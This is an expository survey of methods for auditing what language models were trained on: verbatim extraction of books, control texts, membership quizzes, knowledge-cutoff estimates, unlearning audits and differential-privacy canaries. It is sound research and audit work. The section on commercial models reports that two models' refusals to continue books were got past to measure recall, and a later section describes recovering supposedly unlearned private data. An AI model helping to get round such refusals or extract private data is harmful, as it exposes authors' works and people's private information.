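| Length of the match | Plausible outputs | Approximate limit on the FPR |
|---|---|---|
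| 10 tokens | 1,024 | 98% |
| 20 tokens | About 1 million | 0.1% |
| 50 tokens | About 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² |

A match of ten tokens is not evidence of memorization here, but a match of 50 would be convincing even after a million prompts. The passage also has to be unpredictable. The only plausible continuation of "1 2 3 4" is "5 6 7 8", so even a long match of this kind is not evidence of memorization.

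Short prompts keep the limit low because there are fewer of them and they can reveal little of the answer. A prompt that tells the model to repeat a passage leaves only one plausible output. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested such an instruction on a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, which correctly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages published later.

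They also tested a published method that searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The method counts the sentence as extracted if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. After they slightly relaxed the success criterion, it worked equally well with Llama 2 13B on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for the Brunson quotation was 22 tokens long and contained several of its words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁹ possible 22-token prompts, far more than the number of plausible sentences. When an auditor uses a search like this, the bound has to count every prompt the search could have found.

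Zhang and colleagues call their bound approximate because it treats all plausible outputs as equally likely, and nobody can count those outputs. Real models strongly favour some continuations, so a long text such as a publisher's standard copyright notice may still be easy to predict. The bound shows why length matters, but a court can't use it to calculate an exact error rate.

### Control texts

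An auditor can measure how often predictable text is mistaken for memorized text by running the same test on texts the model can't have trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* ran greedy tests on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 control passages from articles dated after its training cutoff. With 50-token prefixes and 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the controls implied a false positive rate of up to 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been predictable text.

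With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages and just one control passage, which turned out to be text it had already trained on. Short suffixes produced ten times as many matches, but each was much weaker evidence of training. The controls were newer than the training passages, so dates could explain some of the difference between the two groups, as they did in WikiMIA. However, a difference in date is a less plausible explanation for an exact 50-token match than for a slightly lower loss.

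### Books in open models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with public weights for memorized text from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers chose half at random and picked the rest themselves, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta.

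The study took a 50-token prefix and the 50-token suffix that followed it every ten characters through each book. It counted a suffix as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it from the prefix. At 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the suffix. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable suffix. Coverage differs from recall because the auditor supplies real text from the book before every suffix.

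Most models had memorised little of most books. About 0.6% of random sequences from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but that average included books such as *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel, which the model had memorised almost completely. The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds for three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

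| Model | *Harry Potter*, $p$ of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, $p$ of at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, $p$ of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

An average over a whole training set is almost useless for judging how much of one author's book a model has memorised, and so is a result from another model. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but only 4% to 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Among Meta's models of similar size, newer versions had usually memorised more of a given book than older ones.

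The researchers separately tested whether a model could write out a whole book, since high coverage doesn't guarantee that it can. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output. They added a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced nearly the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

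The control texts supported the 0.1% threshold. The researchers ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix came close to the threshold. In one of these novels, none of the roughly 62,000 other suffixes had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵.

### Counting near-exact copies

Requiring an exact match misses passages in which the model changes only a comma or a space. But scoring every close variant is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has over a trillion variants that differ by at most two substituted tokens. Sampling is also slow, because measuring a probability of 0.1% reliably takes about 100,000 attempts.

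The method that Cooper and colleagues published in March 2026 takes advantage of the fact that a memorised passage stays close to the model's most probable choices at almost every step. From the prefix, the software extends the text one token at a time:

1. It extends each partial continuation with its 40 most probable next tokens.
2. It keeps the 20 most probable results and repeats the first step.
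3. After the last token, it keeps all of the up to 800 results and adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the real suffix.

The total is a lower bound on the true probability, since the computation may have dropped some close variants. Computing the total takes about as much processing as 20 ordinary attempts.

They compared this method with greedy extraction on OLMo 2 32B, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The table shows the share of passages they could extract, with 0.1% again as the threshold for the probabilistic test.

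| Test | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test found less than a quarter of the passages that the most inclusive one did. Looser tests could also accept more predictable text, so the researchers ran them on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the training cutoff. The rates stayed close to zero for every version of the test.

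The gap between exact and near-exact extraction was wide for *The Great Gatsby* too. For Llama 2 70B, the probabilistic test found 4,324 extractable sequences, about 39% of those tested. With exact matching alone, it would have found 2,718, about 24%. Of the other 1,606 sequences, 1,289 had no chance of an exact match when the software chose only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Typical differences were small, such as a space after a dash. The researchers suggest the model may have trained on several editions of the novel.

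### Books in commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models on 13 books. They gave each model only the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused plain requests, so the results for those two show what a determined attacker could recover rather than what an ordinary user would see. For each model and book, the researchers mostly report the run that recovered the most text.

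Near-verbatim recall of the first *Harry Potter* novel was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. Recall with Claude was also at least 94% for *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most runs recovered 10% or less. Low recall can still mean a lot of text, since the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words.

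The longest single passage is often better evidence than the total. These are the lengths in words:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* (first novel) | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the numbers do not rank the models by how much they had memorised.

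None of the four developers had published its training data, so the only evidence that the models trained on these passages is the length of the matches. Each match is at least 100 words long, more than twice the length of a 50-token suffix (about 38 words). If each word had two plausible choices, 100 words would allow about 10³⁰ outputs, so a chance match would be very unlikely even over 10,000 prompts.

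GPT-4.1's attempt to reproduce *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters in the right scenes, but none of it matched the novel for 100 words, so recall was zero. The minimum length filters out this kind of resemblance, which a model could learn from summaries and fan pages.

The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. As expected, no model managed to continue even its opening. But this is only one book, and all four also failed on the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3.

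### Other sources for the same words

A long match rules out chance, but it does not show where the model learned the words. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. They still extracted text from four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, so Phi 4 had very probably learned them elsewhere.

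An author's own sentences can spread in the same way. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that the researchers found on many websites. If an auditor extracted only those lines, the result would show that the developer trained on text containing them, which might be a review or a page of quotations rather than the novel itself.

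Quotation is a much weaker explanation when the matches run through a whole book, including passages people are unlikely to quote. Even then, extraction doesn't identify which file the text came from. *The Great Gatsby* is in the public domain in the United States, and a model could have learned it from any of many copies online. For a book under copyright, the source could be a licensed edition or a pirated one.

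Liu and colleagues raise a related objection. They deleted sequences from the training data and retrained their models, which could still complete some of those sequences. However, they found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a deleted passage. The sequences the models could still complete included famous quotations, which they could learn from near-duplicates, and simple patterns, which models trained on other data could often complete too. The suffixes were also only 25 tokens long, and text that short is more likely to be predictable than the 50 tokens used in the book studies.

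In an experiment that trained models on garbled copies of a text, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original when about half of the tokens in each copy were random. Training on overlapping 25-token pieces of the text, padded with random tokens, mostly failed. Someone must start with the original text to make such copies, so the model's output still traces back to it.

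*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that Liu and colleagues' non-members include near-duplicates of training text, and that extraction remains good evidence when an auditor checks it against proper controls. Both papers support the claim that a long, unpredictable match is strong evidence that the developer trained on text containing those words in some form, but does not show that the data contained an exact copy.

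### When extraction fails

All three models in the *Harry Potter* table had trained on *Sandman Slim*, yet almost none of the book could be extracted from them. Failing to extract a book is therefore very weak evidence that a developer left it out of the training data. The experiment with LiRA showed that a high membership score doesn't guarantee that a text can be extracted.

Failure to extract a text does not show that it is absent from the model's weights, because a different prompt may work. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A refusal can also end a test early. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% recall is weak evidence about whether it had memorised the rest.

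Some memorised text is so improbable that no realistic number of prompts would extract it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* demonstrated this by pairing four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. The highest probability of any 50-token suffix in each later book became the threshold for the earlier one, and these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

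By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Coates's book and essentially none of *Killer Instinct*. With a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorised. But an auditor making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of that novel verbatim. For a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of success takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

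An auditor can detect such traces only with token probabilities, and the evidence for each passage rests on a single control book. The highest score in that book serves as the threshold, but it is not a measured false positive rate. The control book, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, also needs cleaning because it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already learned. The researchers removed quotations they could trace to older sources online. An auditor should list every removal, because removing a passage can only lower the threshold, which favours the accuser.

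### Reporting an extraction

Suppose a publisher believes that a model was trained on a novel from 2015 and reports the three closest matches between the model's output and the book. For readers to judge those matches, the report should also give the number of passages tested, every prompt used, and the number of attempts with each prompt, including failures. Three matches from 20 passages are stronger evidence than three matches found after a million prompts. If software searched for the prompts, the report should explain how and show that the prompts did not already contain the text they were meant to extract.

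The publisher should choose the minimum match length before testing. Reasonable minimums are 50 tokens for exact matches and 100 words, the length Ahmed and colleagues used, for near-exact ones. The publisher should also report which differences it ignored, such as spacing or spelling, and the model's version and settings.

The auditor then needs to run the same prompts and settings on control texts. The best control is a novel that the same author published after the developer stopped collecting data, once the auditor has checked it for older quotations. If the author is dead, as Arthur Conan Doyle is, the auditor would have to use recent books by other writers, such as new mysteries for the Sherlock Holmes stories, and say that the match is looser.

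Finally, the publisher should search the web and public training datasets for every extracted passage, including versions with small changes. It should separate out passages that appear in reviews or lists of quotations. If some long passages appear only in copies of the novel, the publisher can conclude that the developer very probably trained on text from one of those copies. Identifying which copy was used would take other evidence, such as the developer's download records.

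## Testing what a model knows or has forgotten

An author who complains that a chatbot "knows my book" may mean that the developer trained on the book, that the chatbot can write out passages, or that it can answer questions about the plot. Each of these can be true without the others.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable. That change is far too small for the model to recite the document, and probably too small for it to answer questions about it. Phi 4 could complete the Bible verses quoted in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but that was not evidence that Microsoft had trained it on the book or that it knew Coates's argument. A model trained on a novel's Wikipedia page, but not on the novel itself, may be able to name the murderer without being able to reproduce a sentence of the novel.

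Auditors who have no access to token probabilities often quiz the model instead. Quizzes take little effort to run and work on most chat services, but auditors can easily mistake a right answer about a book for evidence that the model was trained on it.

### Filling in a missing name

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) wanted to know which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised, because researchers were starting to use these models to study literature. They tested the models with a quiz they called name cloze.

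1. Take a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains one character's name and no other names.
2. Replace the name with a blank.
3. Tell the model that the passage was in its training data, and ask for the missing name. The model has to guess if it is unsure.
4. Do this for 100 passages from the book and record the share of correct answers.

In a quiz on names removed from passages, GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo" for a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* in which a man and his family go out to plant yams after heavy rain. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the quiz, would score 0.6%. One of the researchers took the quiz using only the information in the passages and scored 0%.

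GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first *Harry Potter* novel and 57% on *1984*. It averaged only 3.3% on a sample of bestsellers and 2.0% on English-language novels from outside the United States and Britain.

Chang and colleagues could partly check the method on BERT, an older Google model. BERT scored close to zero on nearly every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. BERT's training data included BookCorpus, which its creators had described as a collection of free books by unpublished authors. The researchers searched a public copy of BookCorpus and found *Fifty Shades of Grey* in it.

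A high score doesn't prove that GPT-4 was trained on a full copy of a novel. They had no GPT-4 training data to search, so they looked up ten-word strings from the novels on the web and found many on review sites and in study guides, as well as in full copies. GPT-4's score correlated with the number of Google results at 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. A model might also recognise the yam planting from a plot summary and supply the hero's name. The score of 0% by the researcher, who wasn't allowed to use outside knowledge, doesn't rule this out.

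A low score is also weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a text. ChatGPT scored 11% on *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, while GPT-4 scored 72%. The stories are in the public domain and all over the web, so both models had very probably trained on them.

The source of a model's knowledge doesn't matter for some audits. Chang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to date passages from novels. Its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books with the highest quiz scores and 14.5 years for the 10% with the lowest. The model may have recognised the famous books and recalled when they came out. A researcher who tested GPT-4 only on famous books would greatly overestimate how well it can date an unfamiliar text, whether the model had learned about those books from the novels themselves or from an encyclopedia.

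### Picking the original from paraphrases

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests recognition with multiple-choice questions. Another language model writes three paraphrases of a passage, and the audited model must pick the original from the four versions. Models tend to favour certain answer letters, so the auditor repeats each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. Thirty passages from a book therefore give 720 answers. The auditor compares the share of correct answers with the share for books published after the model's training.

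A model can recognise much more text than it can reproduce. On books that the developers had probably used in training, ChatGPT picked the original passage 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 did so 73% of the time. When given the first 32 tokens of a passage, ChatGPT came close to the next 32 only 1.4% of the time, and Claude 8.0%.

DE-COP's average AUC was 0.921 on five models that return token probabilities, compared with 0.840 for Min-K%. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers calculated them after choosing the threshold that best separated the same books.

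The larger problem is that the suspect books came out in 2021 or earlier and the comparison books in 2023 or later. The test compares each original only with its own paraphrases, which mention the same names and dates, so the date gap matters less than it did for WikiMIA. But the originals could still be easier to spot in one group than in the other. To check, Duarte and colleagues gave the test to ten people, who were right 34% of the time and did better on the newer books. This rules out an obvious difference in the paraphrases, but not one that only a language model would detect. Nik Khah's experiment with near-synonyms has shown that models tend to prefer an author's own wording, however often they have trained on it.

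The choice of paraphraser also affects the results. Claude 2.1's AUC was 0.948 when an earlier version of Claude wrote the paraphrases and 0.884 when ChatGPT wrote them, probably because Claude is better at recognizing text in its own style.

DE-COP is also much weaker on single passages than on whole books. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) tested it on 600 book passages with GPT-3.5, and its scores ranged from 58 to 63.

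### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used DE-COP to test whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books. The study used 34 books lent by O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher whose chief executive, Tim O'Reilly, is one of the researchers. OpenAI had no licence for the books. Anyone can read chapters one and four of each book and the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter, but only paying customers can read the rest.

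The researchers divided the books into paragraphs of about 120 words, averaged the correct picks for each book, and calculated how well those averages distinguished books published before each model's training cutoff from those published after it.

| Model | Correct picks on books from after the cutoff | AUC, free text | AUC, paywalled text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.64 | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) |
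| GPT-4o Mini | 57% | 0.55 | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.64 | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) |

The first column shows how good the models had become at guessing. GPT-4o picked the original more than three-quarters of the time in books it had supposedly never trained on. This skill alone would not produce a high AUC, since it should help equally with old and new books. But it leaves less room for training to make a difference. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that the test could stop working on single paragraphs once a model guesses right more than 96% of the time, and more recent models may already be close to that.

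The GPT-4o test had an AUC of 0.82, but it used only 24 books, 19 from before the cutoff and five from after it. The older book had the higher score in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of one older and one newer book. For single paragraphs, the AUC was 0.64. When the researchers randomly shuffled the "before" and "after" labels among the books, they got an AUC of 0.82 or more 1.4% of the time. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, although this was one of nine such tests they ran on different models and kinds of text. Shuffling can't rule out that some other difference between the older and newer books explains the result.

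The analysis was repeated with false cutoff dates to look for such a difference. If writing style had drifted steadily, a false cutoff should have separated the books about as well as the real one. False cutoffs before the real date gave paragraph AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.635 for the real date. This is mild evidence against drift, because the 95% interval for the real cutoff ran from 0.504 to 0.750 and so includes all of those lower values. GPT-4o Mini provides a second check, because it had the same cutoff and was given the same quiz but scored close to chance. A date effect should have shown up in both models, unless the smaller one was too weak to detect it.

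Some false cutoffs later than the real one produced higher scores, so the researchers checked the five newest books and found that O'Reilly had put drafts of two of them online before the real cutoff of October 2023. If OpenAI trained on those drafts, the true AUC is higher than reported. Leaving out one of the two books raised GPT-4o's AUC on free and paywalled text combined from 0.79 to 0.86. But the researchers checked for drafts only after seeing odd scores, and leaving out both books leaves only three for comparison.

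The difference between free and paywalled text is less convincing. It was statistically significant overall (p = 0.043), but free text consists largely of chapter openings, which read differently from the rest of a chapter. When the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.74, respectively.

The study gives moderate evidence that GPT-4o was trained on text from some of the paywalled sections. It does not show where OpenAI got that text. All the books tested were in LibGen, a pirate library, but the model could also have learned passages from quotations on other sites or from text users pasted into ChatGPT.

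### Questions about a person

A private individual may care less about any one document than about what a model has learned about them from many. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) use the term "entity-level membership inference" for detecting such knowledge. Their method gives the model a person's name and 20 related names, places or dates as clues, then asks who the person is. It repeats the question with changes, for instance by shuffling the clues, using only some of them or replacing one with a false clue. A classifier then measures how similar the answers are. A model with real information about the person should keep giving the same account, while a model without it should make up a different one each time.

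They tested this on OpenLLaMA 7B, whose training data is mostly public. The best AUC was 0.970 for people and 0.892 for organisations. But the version with the best AUC for people, which shuffled the clues, identified only 26.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while one that used different subsets of the clues identified 72.5%.

These results may depend heavily on how Zhu and Yang made their non-members. They joined the first half of one person's name to the second half of another's and took each clue from a different Wikipedia page, so an invented person's clues do not fit together as a real person's do. A model could give steadier answers about the real person just by summarising the clues. Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model, sometimes replied that the clues for an invented person looked like "a random assortment of names and dates". A fairer test would use real people who are missing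 from the training data, with clues that fit together equally well.

Even a perfect version of this test would show only that the training data contained information about the person, not which document that information came from.

### Estimating a knowledge cutoff

Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the effective cutoff for a given source, which is the date of the version the model matches best. A model with a stated cutoff in 2023 might give tax advice based mainly on 2019 rules.

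They estimated effective cutoffs from 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles.

1. Collect a copy of each article as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each copy.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and average the rest.
4. Find the month with the lowest average.

For Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. For the RedPajama model, it was mid-2019, even though the training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The articles were the same for every model, so a change in how easy they were to read can't explain why the low points differ.

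Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Web crawls pick up many old copies from other sites, and deduplication software misses copies that differ by a few characters. Deliberate repetition can instead move the effective cutoff later. The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times, and when its makers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

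The method needs token probabilities and many dated versions of one source, although a few hundred articles gave nearly the same answer as 5,000. The lowest point often spans several months, so it should be read as a range.

Later studies extended this work. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the method to five more models. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different training stages used data from different periods. It put the likely cutoff of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 at October 2023, while *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists Llama 3.3's reported cutoff as December 2023.

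A developer's stated training cutoff can differ from an audit's estimate without being false. *Re-Search* (2026) lists the cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash as May 2025 and cites an audit of the model's behaviour that estimated July 2025. Both dates could be right because DeepSeek's statement covers only some of the model's training data.

To contradict a stated cutoff, an auditor needs evidence that the model was trained on later text. If a model without web access reliably gives the scores of football matches played after the date, the developer must have trained it on something written later, perhaps during post-training. An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one does not contradict it, because the newer text may be in the training data but outnumbered by older copies. Asking the model for its own cutoff is no substitute for either test. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* measures separately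 how often models answer dated questions correctly and how often they report knowing the answer, and treats any gap between the two as an error in the model's self-report.

### Checking whether a model has unlearned something

Auditors should compare an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted records, not with the original model, since almost any change from the original would look like progress. Unlearning should not aim for the highest possible loss on the deleted records, because a retrained model would still predict ordinary sentences fairly well.

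Suppose a developer tries to make a model unlearn two letters. Models retrained without the letters have an average loss of 2.90 on each, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The unlearned model has a loss of 1.90 on the first letter and 3.90 on the second. Its average is also 2.90, so it passes a test that compares only averages, even though its loss on each letter is ten standard deviations from the retrained average. The developer has hardly removed the first letter, and has suppressed the second so strongly that its high loss reveals it was unlearned.

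Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, showed that this happens in practice. They adapted LiRA to compare two groups of models for each example, those that had trained on it and then unlearned it and those that had never trained on it. If unlearning had worked, the two groups would have similar losses on the example and the test would be right half the time.

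The first experiments used image classifiers. The usual test, which applies a single rule to every example, was right less than 55% of the time against the two best unlearning methods. A test with a separate rule for each example had two to three times as large an advantage over guessing.

They then fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 300 planted examples (100 each of random strings, invented private facts and false answers). The model memorised all 300, and they tried to unlearn each group. In one set of runs, the test for individual examples was still right at least 80% of the time for the private facts and false answers, however long the unlearning went on. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes, then became easier again, and by the tenth pass the test did as well as before unlearning began. A developer who continues until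 the loss is high can therefore undo the benefit of the early passes.

Unlearning also affected data that nobody had asked to remove. With one method for image classifiers, the test became more successful on nearly 70% of the images the developer was supposed to keep. An audit should therefore test a sample of the remaining records too.

These experiments used small fine-tuning sets and many passes over them, which makes traces easier to find than those of a web page used once in pre-training. The test also requires dozens of models trained with and without the records, which an outsider can't produce.

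### Recovering deleted information

Detecting that a record was in the training data is different from recovering its contents. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that standard unlearning benchmarks usually rely on plain questions and don't test whether a cleverer prompt would elicit the answer.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave the auditor the model's weights and full knowledge of the unlearning method. The researchers trained a model to memorise private details, including postcodes, and then applied existing methods to remove them. The auditor considered only letters and digits and, at each position, picked the one to which the model gave the lowest probability. This recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. The unlearning had apparently made the correct characters less likely than all the others. In a model that had never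 trained on a postcode, the correct character would seldom be the least likely.

The highest result, 97%, is for data the model was deliberately trained to memorise. A user who could only read replies might have recovered nothing. Still, a developer who releases a model's weights has to expect this kind of search, and a test using only ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes comparing a model's internal representations, rather than its answers, before and after unlearning to estimate how much information about the deleted data both versions share. This shared information is a possible privacy risk. But a retrained model may also have learned some of it from related text, so the remaining amount needs to be compared with the amount in a retrained model.

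### Models trained without a source or subject

Leaving data out before training avoids the problems of unlearning, but only if the filter removes every copy. The developers of FalconRW, a model trained entirely on web pages, excluded every page from wikipedia.org. When Cheng and colleagues ran their perplexity test, the model still best matched Wikipedia articles from around January 2020. The researchers found copies of the articles from other sites in the public part of its training data.

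Their search shows how to check a filter when the training data is available. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents in the training data. They counted a document as a copy if editing no more than 20% of its length would turn it into some version of the article. A search by web address would have found nothing, so the developers could accurately say they had excluded Wikipedia's site even though the model had trained on its text.

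Filtering a whole subject out of the training data, such as methods for making a weapon, calls for a different test because the claim is about what the model knows. Checking whether particular documents were in the data answers only part of that question. The auditor can also question the model about the subject, but it may work out some answers from general chemistry or biology, and it will guess some correctly on a multiple-choice test. The most informative comparison is with a second model trained in the same way without the filter. If both score about the same, the filter has made little difference to what the model can answer. If the filtered model scores much lower, the auditor still has to check that it lacks the knowledge and isn't just refusing to answer.

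Filters by date are easier to check. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* includes three families of models whose developers used only text from before fixed dates. A model can't reliably infer the results of later elections or football matches from older text, so if it gets many of them right, it must have trained on something the filter missed.

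## Auditing with the developer's cooperation

Unlike an outside auditor, a developer can produce models that were not trained on a given text. The developer can retrain without the text, let an auditor choose at random which texts to include, or provide records of which texts were used and when. With this help, the auditor can calculate, rather than guess, how often a test wrongly identifies a text as training data.

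### Coin flips before training

Suppose a regulator writes 1,000 short documents and tosses a coin for each. It gives the developer only the documents whose coin landed heads, to add to the training data. Once the model is trained, the regulator computes a membership score for each of the 1,000 documents. It guesses "heads" for the 50 with the highest scores and "tails" for the 50 with the lowest. If the model did not train on any of the documents, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and the chance of getting at least 65 out of 100 right is about 0.2%.

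Like the rank test for planted strings, this calculation is valid however much losses vary between training runs, and it needs no outside comparison texts. The regulator could use the same method to check a filter. If a developer says it filters out medical records, the regulator could add invented ones to the raw data before filtering and test whether the model learned them.

The method can't settle a dispute about an article that the developer collected years ago. Retraining the model many times without the article could settle it, but only a small fine-tuning run would take little enough compute to repeat that often.

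The order of the training data can also provide the randomness. When Wang and colleagues used an OLMo 7B checkpoint to separate earlier texts from later ones, they had to stay within the first pass over the data, which ended at step 452,000. After that, the developer reshuffled the data and started again, so any text could appear a second time. Developers who want to keep their data secret could disclose part of the order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which tests whether one company's model derives from another's, suggests disclosing only the relative order of the Wikipedia articles.

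### Differential privacy

Some developers promise that no single record has much influence on their model. Differential privacy makes this promise precise. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of models that training could produce. Training is differentially private if

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D')\in S]+\delta$$

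The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and a smaller value means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. Developers usually achieve differential privacy with an algorithm called DP-SGD, which limits how much each example can contribute to an update and then adds random noise.

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, but the proof or the code may contain a mistake. A membership test can expose one by giving a lower limit. Let $S$ be all the models for which the test says "trained on it". The probability of $S$ is then the TPR if the text was in the data and the FPR if it was not. With δ at zero, the definition becomes

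$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

If a test identifies 20% of members at a 1% FPR, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is at least 20, so ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. A developer's claim that ε is 2 would therefore be wrong.

The auditor can only estimate the TPR and FPR. Suppose the auditor flags 20 of 100 models trained with the text and one of 100 trained without it. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence, the TPR could be as low as 12.7% and the FPR as high as 5.4%, so the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 0.8. With 1,000 models of each kind and the same rates, the lower limit on ε rises to about 2.3.

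The definition also limits what any membership test can achieve on a model with a valid guarantee:

| ε | Highest possible TPR at a 1% FPR | Highest possible accuracy in guessing a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 therefore rules out very little in theory. With an ε of 1, no test could reliably detect a single record, so failing to flag a text would be no evidence that the developer left it out. The guarantee applies to one record at a time, so if the same text fills ten records, the guarantee for that text can weaken to ten times ε.

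### Many canaries in one training run

Training hundreds of models for an audit is rarely practical. One audit trained 250,000 small image models and found an error in a privacy proof, although its researchers said 1,000 would have been enough (Kamath, 2024, *NeurIPS 2023 Outstanding Paper*).

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed that one model can be enough if it contains many canaries. As in the regulator's example, the auditor includes canaries by coin toss and guesses the tosses from the scores, skipping canaries with middling scores. If training has a privacy loss of ε and δ is zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most

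$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

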